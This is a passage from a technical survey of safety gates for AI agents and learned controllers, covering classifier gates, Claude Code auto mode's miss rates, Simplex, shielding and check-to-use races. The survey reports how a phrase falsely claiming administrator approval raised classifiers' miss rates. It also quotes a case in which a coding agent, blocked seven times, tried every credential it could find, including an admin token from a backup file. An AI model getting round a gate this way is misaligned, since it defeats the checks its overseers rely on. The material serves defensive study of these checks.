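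The revocation rule needs one stored bit. The cap needs a counter $n_{k,d}$ for each project $k$ and day $d$. When the agent asks for $v$ more servers, the gate checks whether

$$n_{k,d} + v \le 100,$$

and if so it allows the request and adds $v$ to the counter. Each day gets a new counter, so the gate never has to reset one, although it does need a date from a clock that the agent can't change.

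Checking a rule before deployment is harder than enforcing it. An engineer may want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. For caps of this kind, Ray shows that a program can always find the answer. The counter only goes up and the rule only compares it with 100, so all values above 100 are equivalent. The program can therefore replace the count $n$ with $\min(n, 101)$, which leaves 102 possible values. Projects don't affect each other's counters, so if any project can exceed its cap, it can do so alone, and the program only has to examine one project. These two steps make the infinite search finite. The search needs memory polynomial in the size of the rules (the complexity class PSPACE), but it may take a very long time.

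That guarantee no longer holds if counters can also go down. Two counters that rise, fall and can be tested for zero are enough to simulate any computer program, a classical result about Minsky machines. Ray builds a rule that blocks an action exactly when the simulated program halts. A tool that could always determine whether a rule will ever block anything would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Counters that only go up have the same power if rules can compare them with each other, as in "never delete more servers than you have created".

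A gate could still easily enforce that rule by comparing two numbers at each deletion, and an engineer could probably analyse it by hand. But Ray's result means no review tool can handle every rule set in a language that permits such counters. Cedar's designers faced a similar choice and left out general loops so that a solver could compare policies.

### Rules that need judgement

Everything so far assumes that the gate can look up the facts it needs, but it can't look up whether an email contains personal data or whether a volume is important unless someone has recorded the answer. A rule can instead use a recorded fact that serves nearly the same purpose, as the volume rules do when they require a surviving copy. Alternatively, a classifier can supply the answer. ShieldAgent, for example, mixes deterministic conditions with ones that a language model evaluates, according to the survey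 of related systems in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026).

A classifier usually produces a score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$. It can make two kinds of error:

$$\alpha = \Pr(\text{block} \mid \text{permitted}), \qquad \beta = \Pr(\text{allow} \mid \text{violation}).$$

A gate's rate of false blocks is $\alpha$, and its rate of missed violations is $\beta$. Raising the threshold lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$. The lowest $\alpha$ achievable for each $\beta$ forms a curve (the ROC curve, in statistics), and Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 to show that no gate using the same information can do better than this curve. Combining thresholds therefore doesn't help, though better information can.

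Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed example. Auto mode replaces many of the coding agent's permission prompts with a two-stage language-model classifier. The quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaches |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
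| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but raises the miss rate to more than one in six. That rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history, just as a user who says "cut our cloud bill" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete a particular volume.

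*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives an example of how better information helps. Auto mode allowed a database migration the user had requested, but the command also dropped three tables. The researchers ran the command in a sandbox and gave an approver a report of its effects, which showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. That was enough evidence to block the command without reading the program behind it.

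People also make these errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer on a production system. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

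A classifier's error rates depend heavily on the cases. Anthropic's improvements cut auto mode's miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions, but Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the rate on real traffic. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder test, with 128 scenarios about tasks such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which is why besthub.dev sees no contradiction with the 17%. Auto mode also lets some operations, including file edits inside the project, through without a check, so some of the actions never reached the classifier. The classifier still missed 70% of those that did.

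Ray found a similar gap with Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier. It missed 15% of the violations in a small hand-written set and 46% in a public benchmark, with about the same rate of false blocks on both. Operators will have to test a classifier on volumes to find out how well it recognises the important ones.

### A small miss rate, many times over

Even a good classifier will miss something if it faces enough violations. If each miss is independent and has probability $\beta$, the chance that at least one of $H$ violating proposals gets through is

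$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

With a 1% miss rate and 200 violating proposals, the chance of at least one miss is $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$, or 87%. At a 17% miss rate, four violating proposals are enough to make a miss more likely than not. To keep the chance of any miss at 5% over 200 violating proposals, the classifier could miss only about one in 3,900.

The 200 here are violations, and presumably most proposals aren't. If one proposal in a hundred is a violation, the risk is about 2% over 200 proposals and reaches 87% after 20,000. A busy fleet of agents could make that many quickly.

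Independence is also a strong assumption. If the agent repeats one forbidden request and the classifier always gives it the same score, then either every attempt gets through or none does, and the risk stays at 1%. The risk can also be higher than the formula gives. Without independence, we know only that it is at most $H\beta$. For 200 violations at 1%, that bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

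Ray uses this bound to set thresholds that guarantee a risk below $\delta$ over $H$ proposals. The method allows each proposal a miss rate of $\delta/H$. It takes the scores of $n$ known violations and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, where $k = \lfloor (n+1)\delta/H \rfloor$. If $k$ is zero, the gate has to block everything. For a 5% risk over 200 proposals, that happens with fewer than 3,999 known violations. Few operators will have that many examples of agents trying to delete important volumes. Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing by $H$, but it needs recorded runs that resemble the future ones.

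The shortage of examples largely determined the results of Ray's own test. He had 23 models score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in an agent's tools can hijack the agent. At a 5% target, the method made all 23 models block everything. At 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions. Ray gave the models only the text of the instructions, without the tool calls or the surrounding conversation, so a gate with more context might do considerably better.

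In a second, more worrying test, Ray added a short phrase to each attack claiming that an administrator had approved it. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven models tested, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. This is one reason Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the output of its tools before passing a session to the classifier. Caps and revocation rules don't need this protection because they don't use the text as input.

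### When a block changes the next proposal

All these calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent usually responds to a block by doing something else. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the migration example, the agent responded to the reason as intended by backing up the database and running only the migration script.

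On a live system, blocking a request could also lead an agent to attempt something arguably worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) quotes the final message of a coding agent that had tried to clear a calendar lock in a test environment. The gate blocked the request seven times. The agent reported that it had been blocked with every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

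Ray proves that logs from an ungated agent can't show how it will react to being blocked. The proof uses two agents that each make two proposals, and a classifier that gives every proposal the same score. Each agent's first proposal is sometimes a violation. If the gate allows it, the second is always harmless, so without a gate the two agents produce identical logs. After a block, the first agent's next proposal is harmless, but the second agent's is sometimes another violation. To guarantee that no violation gets through, the gate must block the first agent once and the second agent twice, so it blocks more harmless proposals from the second agent. Audit mode can't distinguish the two agents either, because it never blocks anything.

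A gate with a memory of its own blocks can block fewer good proposals. Ray constructed a two-step example in which a blocked violation tends to lead to another one, and calculated the best gate that keeps the risk at 5%. With full memory, that gate blocks 0.55 good proposals per run on average, compared with 1.14 for a gate that applies one fixed threshold at both steps. The model is invented, so these numbers illustrate the effect but don't estimate its size for real agents.

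Ray ran a small open-weight agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate, for 949 runs each. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter classifier with a threshold of 0.5, and the lenient gate used a 7-billion-parameter classifier with a threshold of 0.7.

| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
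| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, but it blocked 78% of calls, and any gate that blocks that many would stop most attacks. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate still cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate reduced attacks by so little that the difference could be due to chance.

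Ray then repeated the runs on the three parts of the benchmark where attacks had worked, and compared the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each gate. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking an action sometimes led the agent to carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed.

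That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than Ray suggests. The ungated agent fell for 45 attacks on these 389 combinations in the original experiment and 38 in the repeat, so results vary between runs even without a gate. This variation may explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate. Comparing two runs of the ungated agent pair by pair would give an estimate of how many.

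## Limits and fallbacks around learned controllers

When a gate blocks the deletion of a volume, the volume remains, and the company pays for storage it may not need. Blocking a cooling controller is riskier. If a gate blocks a new fan speed, the fans keep running at the old one, which may be wrong within minutes because the servers are still producing heat. Even a rule that a gate can enforce in Ray's sense may therefore be unsafe to enforce by blocking alone. If a controller sends new settings many times an hour, its gate needs a substitute for any setting it blocks, such as a smaller change or the output of a simpler controller.

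### Limits on an autoscaler

The easiest replacement is the nearest permitted number. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this clamping in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. For example, to clamp a number $u$ to the range from −1 to 1, the gate computes $\max(-1, \min(1, u))$, which leaves numbers inside the range unchanged and moves all others to the nearer end.

Suppose a service runs on 100 replicas (identical copies of a program) and a learned autoscaler proposes 12. The gate has two limits: it cuts the count by at most 20% every ten minutes, and it never goes below 60. If $n$ is the current count and $p$ is a lower proposal, the new count is

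$$n' = \max(p,\ 0.8\,n,\ 60).$$

The autoscaler keeps proposing 12, with this result:

| Minute | Replicas before | Lowest count after a 20% cut | Replicas after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| 20 | 64 | 51.2 | 60 |

The gate has to apply the 20% limit over the whole ten minutes. If it applied the limit to each proposal separately and the autoscaler ran every minute, the third proposal would already bring the service down to the floor.

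Suppose a service receives 6,800 requests per second and each replica handles 100, so it needs 68 replicas. A broken metrics feed reports no traffic, and the autoscaler proposes 12 replicas. Without limits, the service immediately loses about 82% of its requests. With limits, it runs on 80 replicas for the first ten minutes and handles all its traffic, then drops to 64 replicas and loses about 6% of requests. From minute 20 it runs on 60 replicas and loses about 12% until someone fixes the feed.

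If traffic really has fallen to 1,200 requests per second, 12 is the right number, but the gate still produces 80, 64 and 60 and leaves 48 replicas idle. A proposal of 60 would produce the same sequence. The formula doesn't include traffic, so the limits can't detect an error. They only slow it down and cap the damage, which gives someone time to notice.

Detecting the problem requires other evidence, such as a separate count of requests at the load balancer. An alarm could also fire when the gate has overridden the autoscaler by a wide margin several times in a row. The gate would then have to log both the proposed value (12) and the applied value (80).

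If increases were also limited to 20% per ten minutes, going from 60 back to 100 would take three steps (72, 86, 100), and the service would drop requests in the meantime. A designer may therefore want a looser limit on increases, although a runaway increase costs money. After its October 2025 outage, AWS planned to limit the capacity a load balancer can remove.

### A simple controller in reserve

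Fixed limits allowed the cut to 64 because they did not account for traffic. The Simplex architecture allows a proposed change only if a simple, trusted controller could still keep the system safe afterward.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example. An engineer has two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proven correct and a fast one that nobody can prove correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder items but not add, delete or change them. The wrapper then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

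A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. But it may be possible to say whether its result is recoverable. Simplex does this at each step:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the simple controller could keep the system within its limits from that state onwards, the command goes ahead.
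4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The third step depends on the difference between an allowed state and a recoverable one. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. If its brakes can slow it at a rate $b$, the car is recoverable at distance $d$ from the wall only if its speed is at most $\sqrt{2bd}$.

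Write $C$ for the set of recoverable states, $F$ for the model that predicts the next state, $x$ for the current state, $u$ for the proposed command and $u_b$ for the simple controller's command. The rule is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } F(x,u) \in C \\ u_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $C$, it stays there. A proposed command goes ahead only if it leads back into $C$, and by definition the simple controller can always keep the system in $C$. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the untrusted controller, so it still holds after retraining.

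For the autoscaler, assume that traffic $L$ can grow by at most 200 requests per second each minute and that new replicas take five minutes to start. The simple controller orders enough replicas for the highest traffic possible when they arrive. The monitor runs once a minute, so if it approves a cut now, it can't reverse the decision until a minute later, and the new replicas arrive five minutes after that. The remaining replicas must be able to handle six minutes of growth:

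$$100\,n \ge L + 6 \times 200.$$

At 6,800 requests per second, the rule requires at least 80 replicas, so it allows the first cut but blocks the cut to 64. Even 68 replicas, which could handle the current traffic, would be too few to recover if traffic grew. If traffic really fell to 1,200 requests per second, the rule would let the autoscaler cut to 24 replicas, below the fixed floor of 60.

One of the six minutes covers the gap between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this margin as a common technique, in which the recoverable region is shrunk by the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the time step.

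The scheme can fail if the monitor reads the same broken feed as the autoscaler. Then $L = 0$ in the inequality, the rule requires only 12 replicas, and the bad proposal passes. Sha requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers planned for. A shared sensor can easily break the first condition without any change to the code.

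The simple controller can be a mature design. The Boeing 777's backup flight control is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The controller also doesn't always need advance proof, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace with checks while the system runs in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In the checks Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor simulates the backup's plan before relying on it, and if the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. Someone still has to write the switching rule for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out for systems with deep-learning components.

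### Switching back and false alarms

After a switch, the designer has to decide when the learned controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) say in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that traditional Simplex never returns control. They add a way to return it and to retrain the neural network that caused the switch. Returning control as soon as the danger has passed can cause chatter, in which the two controllers repeatedly take over from each other. An autoscaler would then keep starting and stopping replicas. Hobbs and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for switching and for switching back, or keeping the backup in control until some release condition is met.

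The gate can also avoid chatter by making the smallest change that keeps the system recoverable. For the autoscaler, this means replacing 12 with 80 rather than handing over control. The gate is then a clamp again, but its lower limit moves with traffic.

Operators may also stop using a gate that intervenes too often. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when a crash is imminent. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn that became a dive. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. That ranking makes sense when users can switch the system off,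 as operators usually can with a gate.

### Shields computed from a model

The recoverable states were easy to work out by hand for one autoscaler with three numbers. Shielding computes them from a written rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for controllers that learn by trial and error and may try almost anything while learning.

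The method treats control as a game. On each turn, the environment makes any move that the model permits, and then the controller chooses an action. An algorithm marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It also marks every state from which the environment can force the controller into a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. In state $g$, after observation $\ell$, the shield permits the actions

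$$\{a : \delta(g, \ell, a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Their algorithm models this as a game with 602 states and produces a shield that doesn't let the controller open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The algorithm derived this limit, which isn't in the rules, by looking ahead. From 93 litres, three seconds at 2 litres per second bring the tank to 99, but from 94 they would bring it to 100.

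The shield can sit before the controller and give it a list of permitted actions, or after it and replace unsafe actions with safe ones. The second arrangement also works with a finished controller that takes no account of the shield. In both cases, the shield blocks an action only if, according to its model of the system, the action could lead to a violation. It therefore blocks no more than the model requires, though some blocked actions may be harmless in the real system.

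The safety proof likewise shows that the rule can be broken only after the environment does something the model excludes. If the pipe delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres takes the tank to 102 before the valve is allowed to close. The construction counts every state in which the model has proved wrong as a permanent win for the controller, so the shield permits every action from then on. That makes sense for a proof about environments that fit the model, but a designer would want an alarm and a fallback at that point.

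One response is to use a less specific model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield is sound against an adversary that controls the uncertain parts of the environment. The adversary can still act only within the model's range of uncertainty, and a wider range generally means more blocking. For example, if the tank's model allowed inflows of up to 3 litres per second, the valve would have to stay shut above 90.

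The known width of a tank's pipe limits the flow, but nothing comparable limits the traffic to a web service. The 200 requests per second in the autoscaler's inequality is an engineer's estimate, and a product launch could exceed it. With both Simplex and shielding, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

### Google's data-centre cooling, 2018

In August 2018, Google announced that a learned controller was directly running the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, then picks the remaining ones that should use the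 least energy while meeting safety constraints written by the data centre's operators.

The chosen actions then go to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out, so an error in the cloud's list need not reach the cooling plant. If the learned controller breaks a constraint anyway, the plant moves gradually to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules take over. This is close to Simplex, although Google doesn't claim to have proved that the rules can always recover.

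Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. Google had deliberately restricted the controller to a narrow range of operation, which reduced the savings. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% for the earlier version, in which people decided whether to carry out each recommendation. The two figures may come from different sites or baselines, so the difference between them may not show how much the safety limits reduced savings.

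The announcement doesn't report how many actions either check rejected or how often control reverted to the ordinary rules. It shows that a learned controller can save a lot of energy within fixed limits, but not how much those limits contributed to safety.

### Learning agents on Azure servers, 2022

Four years later, Wang, Berger and colleagues at Microsoft, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin did measure what safeguards contribute, by deliberately breaking learned controllers (*SOL*, 2022). They also examined the 77 management programs that ran on servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The paper calls these programs agents, but they are unrelated to language models. None of them learned on the server at the time, and the researchers judged that 35% could benefit from doing so.

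SOL is a framework for building such programs. It runs two separate loops. The model loop collects data, discards readings that fail a validity check, updates the model and makes a prediction with an expiry time. SOL tests the model's accuracy at intervals and, while the model is failing, sends a cautious default prediction instead of the model's own. The action loop waits a limited time for a prediction, then acts with or without one. It also monitors the effect on customers and stops the program if that effect becomes bad enough. Operators can call a clean-up function at any time to restore the server to its normal state, even if the program has crashed.

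The researchers built three programs this way. The first decides every second whether to run processors faster than normal, which helps some workloads and wastes power on others. It falls back to normal speed after five seconds without a valid prediction. The second lends idle processor cores to other jobs, and its fallback is to return them all. The third moves less-used memory to slower, cheaper hardware.

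| Fault | Effect measured | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of speed readings invalid | Performance | −17% | No loss |
| Model always picks the top speed | Power | +268% | +18% |
| Prediction 30 seconds late | Power | +36% | +3% |
| Core-lending model trained on misleading data | Slowest 1% of customer requests | Up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| Memory use that is hard to learn | Time within service target | 66% | 90% |

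The 268% comes from a workload that depends on the disk and gains nothing from a faster processor. The same broken model did well on a workload that always benefits from the higher speed. A gate that only checked for damage wouldn't have detected the fault there until the workload changed.

The memory experiment shows why SOL checks both the model and its effects. With only the check on effects, the program recovered quickly from brief problems but took several minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate. Adding the check on the model's accuracy avoided the slow recovery, because the program had already switched to default predictions. The program still missed its target 10% of the time.

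These are large improvements, but they come from single-server tests with faults that the researchers chose, and each fault matched a safeguard they had built. The tests didn't measure how often such faults occur in production, or what happens with a fault nobody anticipated. In the autoscaler example, SOL's validity check could catch a feed that reports an impossible value, but it would pass a feed stuck at a plausible 1,200 requests per second. That error would show up only in the accuracy check or in customers' failed requests.

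SOL's checks are deterministic, but some use averages over time. The accuracy check on processor speed uses the last ten one-second rounds, so an auditor would need readings from all ten to reproduce a switch, not just the last one.

### Learned policies inside the operating system

More recent work moves these checks into the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides which program runs next and how programs share memory. SIGOPS's *LDOS* sets out a plan for an operating system that makes such decisions with learned policies, because fixed ones rest on assumptions about hardware and workloads that no longer hold. The slides for *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) present kernel developers' objection as "Keep Your Damn Models Out of My Kernel!" The reasons listed are unsafe decisions on inputs that the model never saw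 in training, the time a model takes to run, and opaque decisions that are hard to reproduce.

Saxena and colleagues propose that developers write guardrails for a learned policy and that a framework compile them into monitors that can run inside the kernel. This puts the check next to the decision, which matters because a kernel can't wait even one second for a result, but it also leaves less time for the check. The autoscaler's monitor has time to simulate several minutes of traffic, while a monitor that runs at every scheduling decision would have to use much less computation.

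Simplex is still the usual starting point for physical systems with learned parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, uses it as the runtime layer because testing and proof beforehand cannot guarantee that the system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. The layer's safety constraints come from verification, and its thresholds come from failures observed in testing. A kind of failure that never came up in testing may therefore have no threshold to catch it.

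## State that changes between the check and the action

The autoscaler's safety rule kept enough spare capacity for a minute of traffic growth because its monitor ran only once a minute. A deletion has no such margin, so if a machine attaches the idle volume one second after the gate reads "not attached", the deletion destroys a disk in use.

Programmers call this a check-to-use race, or TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). The gate computes $g(a, s_1, r)$ from the state $s_1$ at the time of the check, but the action is safe only if $g(a, s_2, r)$ is also "allow", where $s_2$ is the state when the change takes effect. Deterministic gates have this problem too. An auditor who reruns the gate on the stored inputs will get the same verdict, because it was correct for $s_1$.

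The risk grows with the length of the gap. If changes to a record arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of length $w$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda w}.$$

A record that changes once an hour on average has about a 0.06% chance of changing during a two-second gap between the check and the action. If a person takes half an hour to approve the action, the chance is 39%. The output of a dry run becomes outdated at the same rate.

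### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a check-to-use race took down DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Programs reach DynamoDB by name, and DNS, the internet's directory, translates that name into the addresses of load balancers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that manage these DNS records. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly issues a new plan listing which ones to use and the weight each should get. Three copies of the Enactor run independently and write the plans into Route 53, Amazon's DNS service.

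Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of endpoints (the names that customers connect to), which normally takes little time. On this occasion one Enactor, here called A, fell far behind another, B. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. A picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the plan in force.
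2. A has to retry its updates on several endpoints, while the Planner issues dozens of newer plans.
3. B applies plan 145 to every endpoint and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old.
4. A reaches the main endpoint and writes plan 110 over plan 145.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, which is now the active plan, and the endpoint has no addresses left.

A's check was correct at step 1 and out of date by step 4.

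The Enactors did have locks and atomic writes. In a talk automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained that each endpoint has a lock, stored as a text record in Route 53. Every update first deletes and recreates that record, and if another Enactor has taken the lock, the whole update fails. So each write depended on the Enactor still holding the lock, but not on its plan still being newer. The designers had accepted that an Enactor might briefly install an older plan, because a newer one would soon replace it. They hadn't expected an Enactor to install a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

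The sequence would have stopped if the write at step 4 had required plan 110 to be newer than the plan in force, or if the deletion at step 5 had required that no endpoint was using the plan. Route 53 would have had to evaluate either condition in the same step as the write or deletion it applied to.

The lock also made random timing a poor assumption. A fell behind because other Enactors kept getting the lock first and using it to install newer plans. These installs lengthened the gap between A's check and its action, and changed the state during that gap.

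Another safeguard then blocked the repair. Every update also had to point a rollback record at the previously active plan, in the same transaction. That plan no longer existed and the code couldn't handle its absence, so every later update failed. Engineers had to restore the records by hand, finishing at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began.

The wider disruption lasted almost twelve hours longer. New virtual machines couldn't start for much of the night, and when they could, their network configuration arrived late. The load balancers' health-check system put some of these machines into service before their networks were ready. Checks then alternated between failing and passing, even for healthy machines. The automation removed capacity from DNS after each failure and restored it after each success. This extra work slowed the health checks and triggered automatic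 failovers between zones, which took out more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the failovers off, and the healthy capacity came back.

AWS does not describe any of this automation as machine learning, but the lesson about the check does not depend on how the Planner chose its plans. The same race condition would have occurred with a learned planner that issued perfect plans.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) shows how easily a model of a system can hide a fault. The post starts from a model by Younas (2025), written for a tool that tries every possible order of events. ChatGPT translated it into another modelling language, TLA+, and turned the Enactor's work into a single uninterrupted step, so no race could occur. When the author split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the tool found a sequence of events that deletes the active plan.

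AWS built its own TLA+ model after the outage. According to Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), the model showed that the original design didn't have the race and that later changes had introduced it. A proof of the original design would therefore have succeeded, and engineers would have had to repeat it after each change to catch the race.

### Gaps between an agent's tool calls

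A language-model agent usually reads something with one tool call, generates text, and then acts with another call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between the two calls in a simulated Slack workspace. Reddy and colleagues' rule requires an agent to read a record before writing to it, but the record can still change between the read and the write.

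To find out how common the pattern is, Lilienthal and Hong took the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, removed those with injected attacks or fewer than two tool calls, and examined the remaining 66, which they call TOCTOU-Bench, by hand. In 56 of them, an early call reads something such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having changed. The tasks cover banking, messaging, travel and office work, so they provide little evidence of how often infrastructure tasks have the same structure, though "find an idle volume, then delete it" clearly does.

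They then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. A monitor for detecting risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases when run on the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% when run on the agent's own plans. GPT-4o had labelled the pairs using only the tools' descriptions, not the user's request, which probably explains much of the poor result.

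The most effective defence combined the two calls into one tool, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong describe this tool as atomic, but another program can still change the record during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the service that stores it prevents this. By the formula above, if a record changes once an hour, 10,000 actions would encounter about five changes with the longer gap and have roughly a one-in-five chance of encountering any with the shorter one. That is a large improvement for a tool that needs no support from the service.

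With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

Browser agents have the same problem, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey by Rashidi (2026), cites work that found this race condition in ten open-source browser agents. Rashidi treats permission that software checks once and then trusts indefinitely as one of four root causes of the problems described in 39 papers.

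### Checking again at the write

A write-time check evaluates its condition in the same atomic step as the change, so no other write can come between them. For the idle volume, a designer could choose among five methods:

- A global epoch is one counter for the whole system, which goes up with every write. The deletion proceeds only if the counter hasn't moved since the agent's read.
- A version number does the same for a single record. The deletion proceeds only if the volume's own record is unchanged.
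- A write-time predicate tests the facts themselves, such as whether the volume is attached, and ignores other changes.
- A serializable transaction reads the facts, checks them and writes, and the database guarantees a result that some one-at-a-time order of transactions could have produced. If another write conflicts, the database cancels the transaction and the program tries again.
- A row lock makes other writers wait until the check and the write are both finished.

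As a predicate, most of the volume's rules fit into a single database statement:

```sql
UPDATE volumes
SET    status = 'deleted'
WHERE  id = 'vol-A'
  AND  status = 'available'
  AND  attached_to IS NULL
  AND  owner_approved
  AND  NOT legal_hold
  AND  (retain_until IS NULL OR retain_until <= now())
  AND  snapshot_complete
  AND  snapshot_survives_deletion
  AND  snapshot_time > last_write;
```

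The database reports how many rows it changed. One row means the deletion went ahead, and zero means at least one condition no longer held. For a version check, the designer would keep the `id` line and replace the lines after it with `AND version = 17`, where 17 is the version at the time of the read.

This protects the volume only if programs that attach it go through the same record with a matching condition, `status = 'available'`. Otherwise, one of them could attach the volume just after its deletion. The cloud provider usually owns the real record, so its interface has to accept a condition. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists some existing mechanisms: the If-Match header in web requests, resource versions in Kubernetes, and condition expressions in DynamoDB. If an interface offers none of these, a gate in front of it can shorten the time between the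 check and the action but can't eliminate it.

Holding a lock while a model generates its answer, or while a person decides whether to approve it, would make everyone else wait. The transaction therefore has to start after the agent's proposal and any approval, and it has to read the facts again.

### Harmless changes

All five methods can stop the deletion of a newly attached volume, but some also stop deletions that are still safe. Zheng and colleagues compared the methods in a study first posted in September 2026, using a test system called ShiftGuard. ShiftGuard covers 16 operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, granting a role and promoting a snapshot (making a checked copy of the data the current one). They paired changes that make an action unsafe with similar changes that don't. In their snapshot example, the agent has read version 17 of a snapshot that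 passed validation.

| Change before the write | Epoch | Version | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Audit field changes, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Note added to a separate telemetry table, version stays 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

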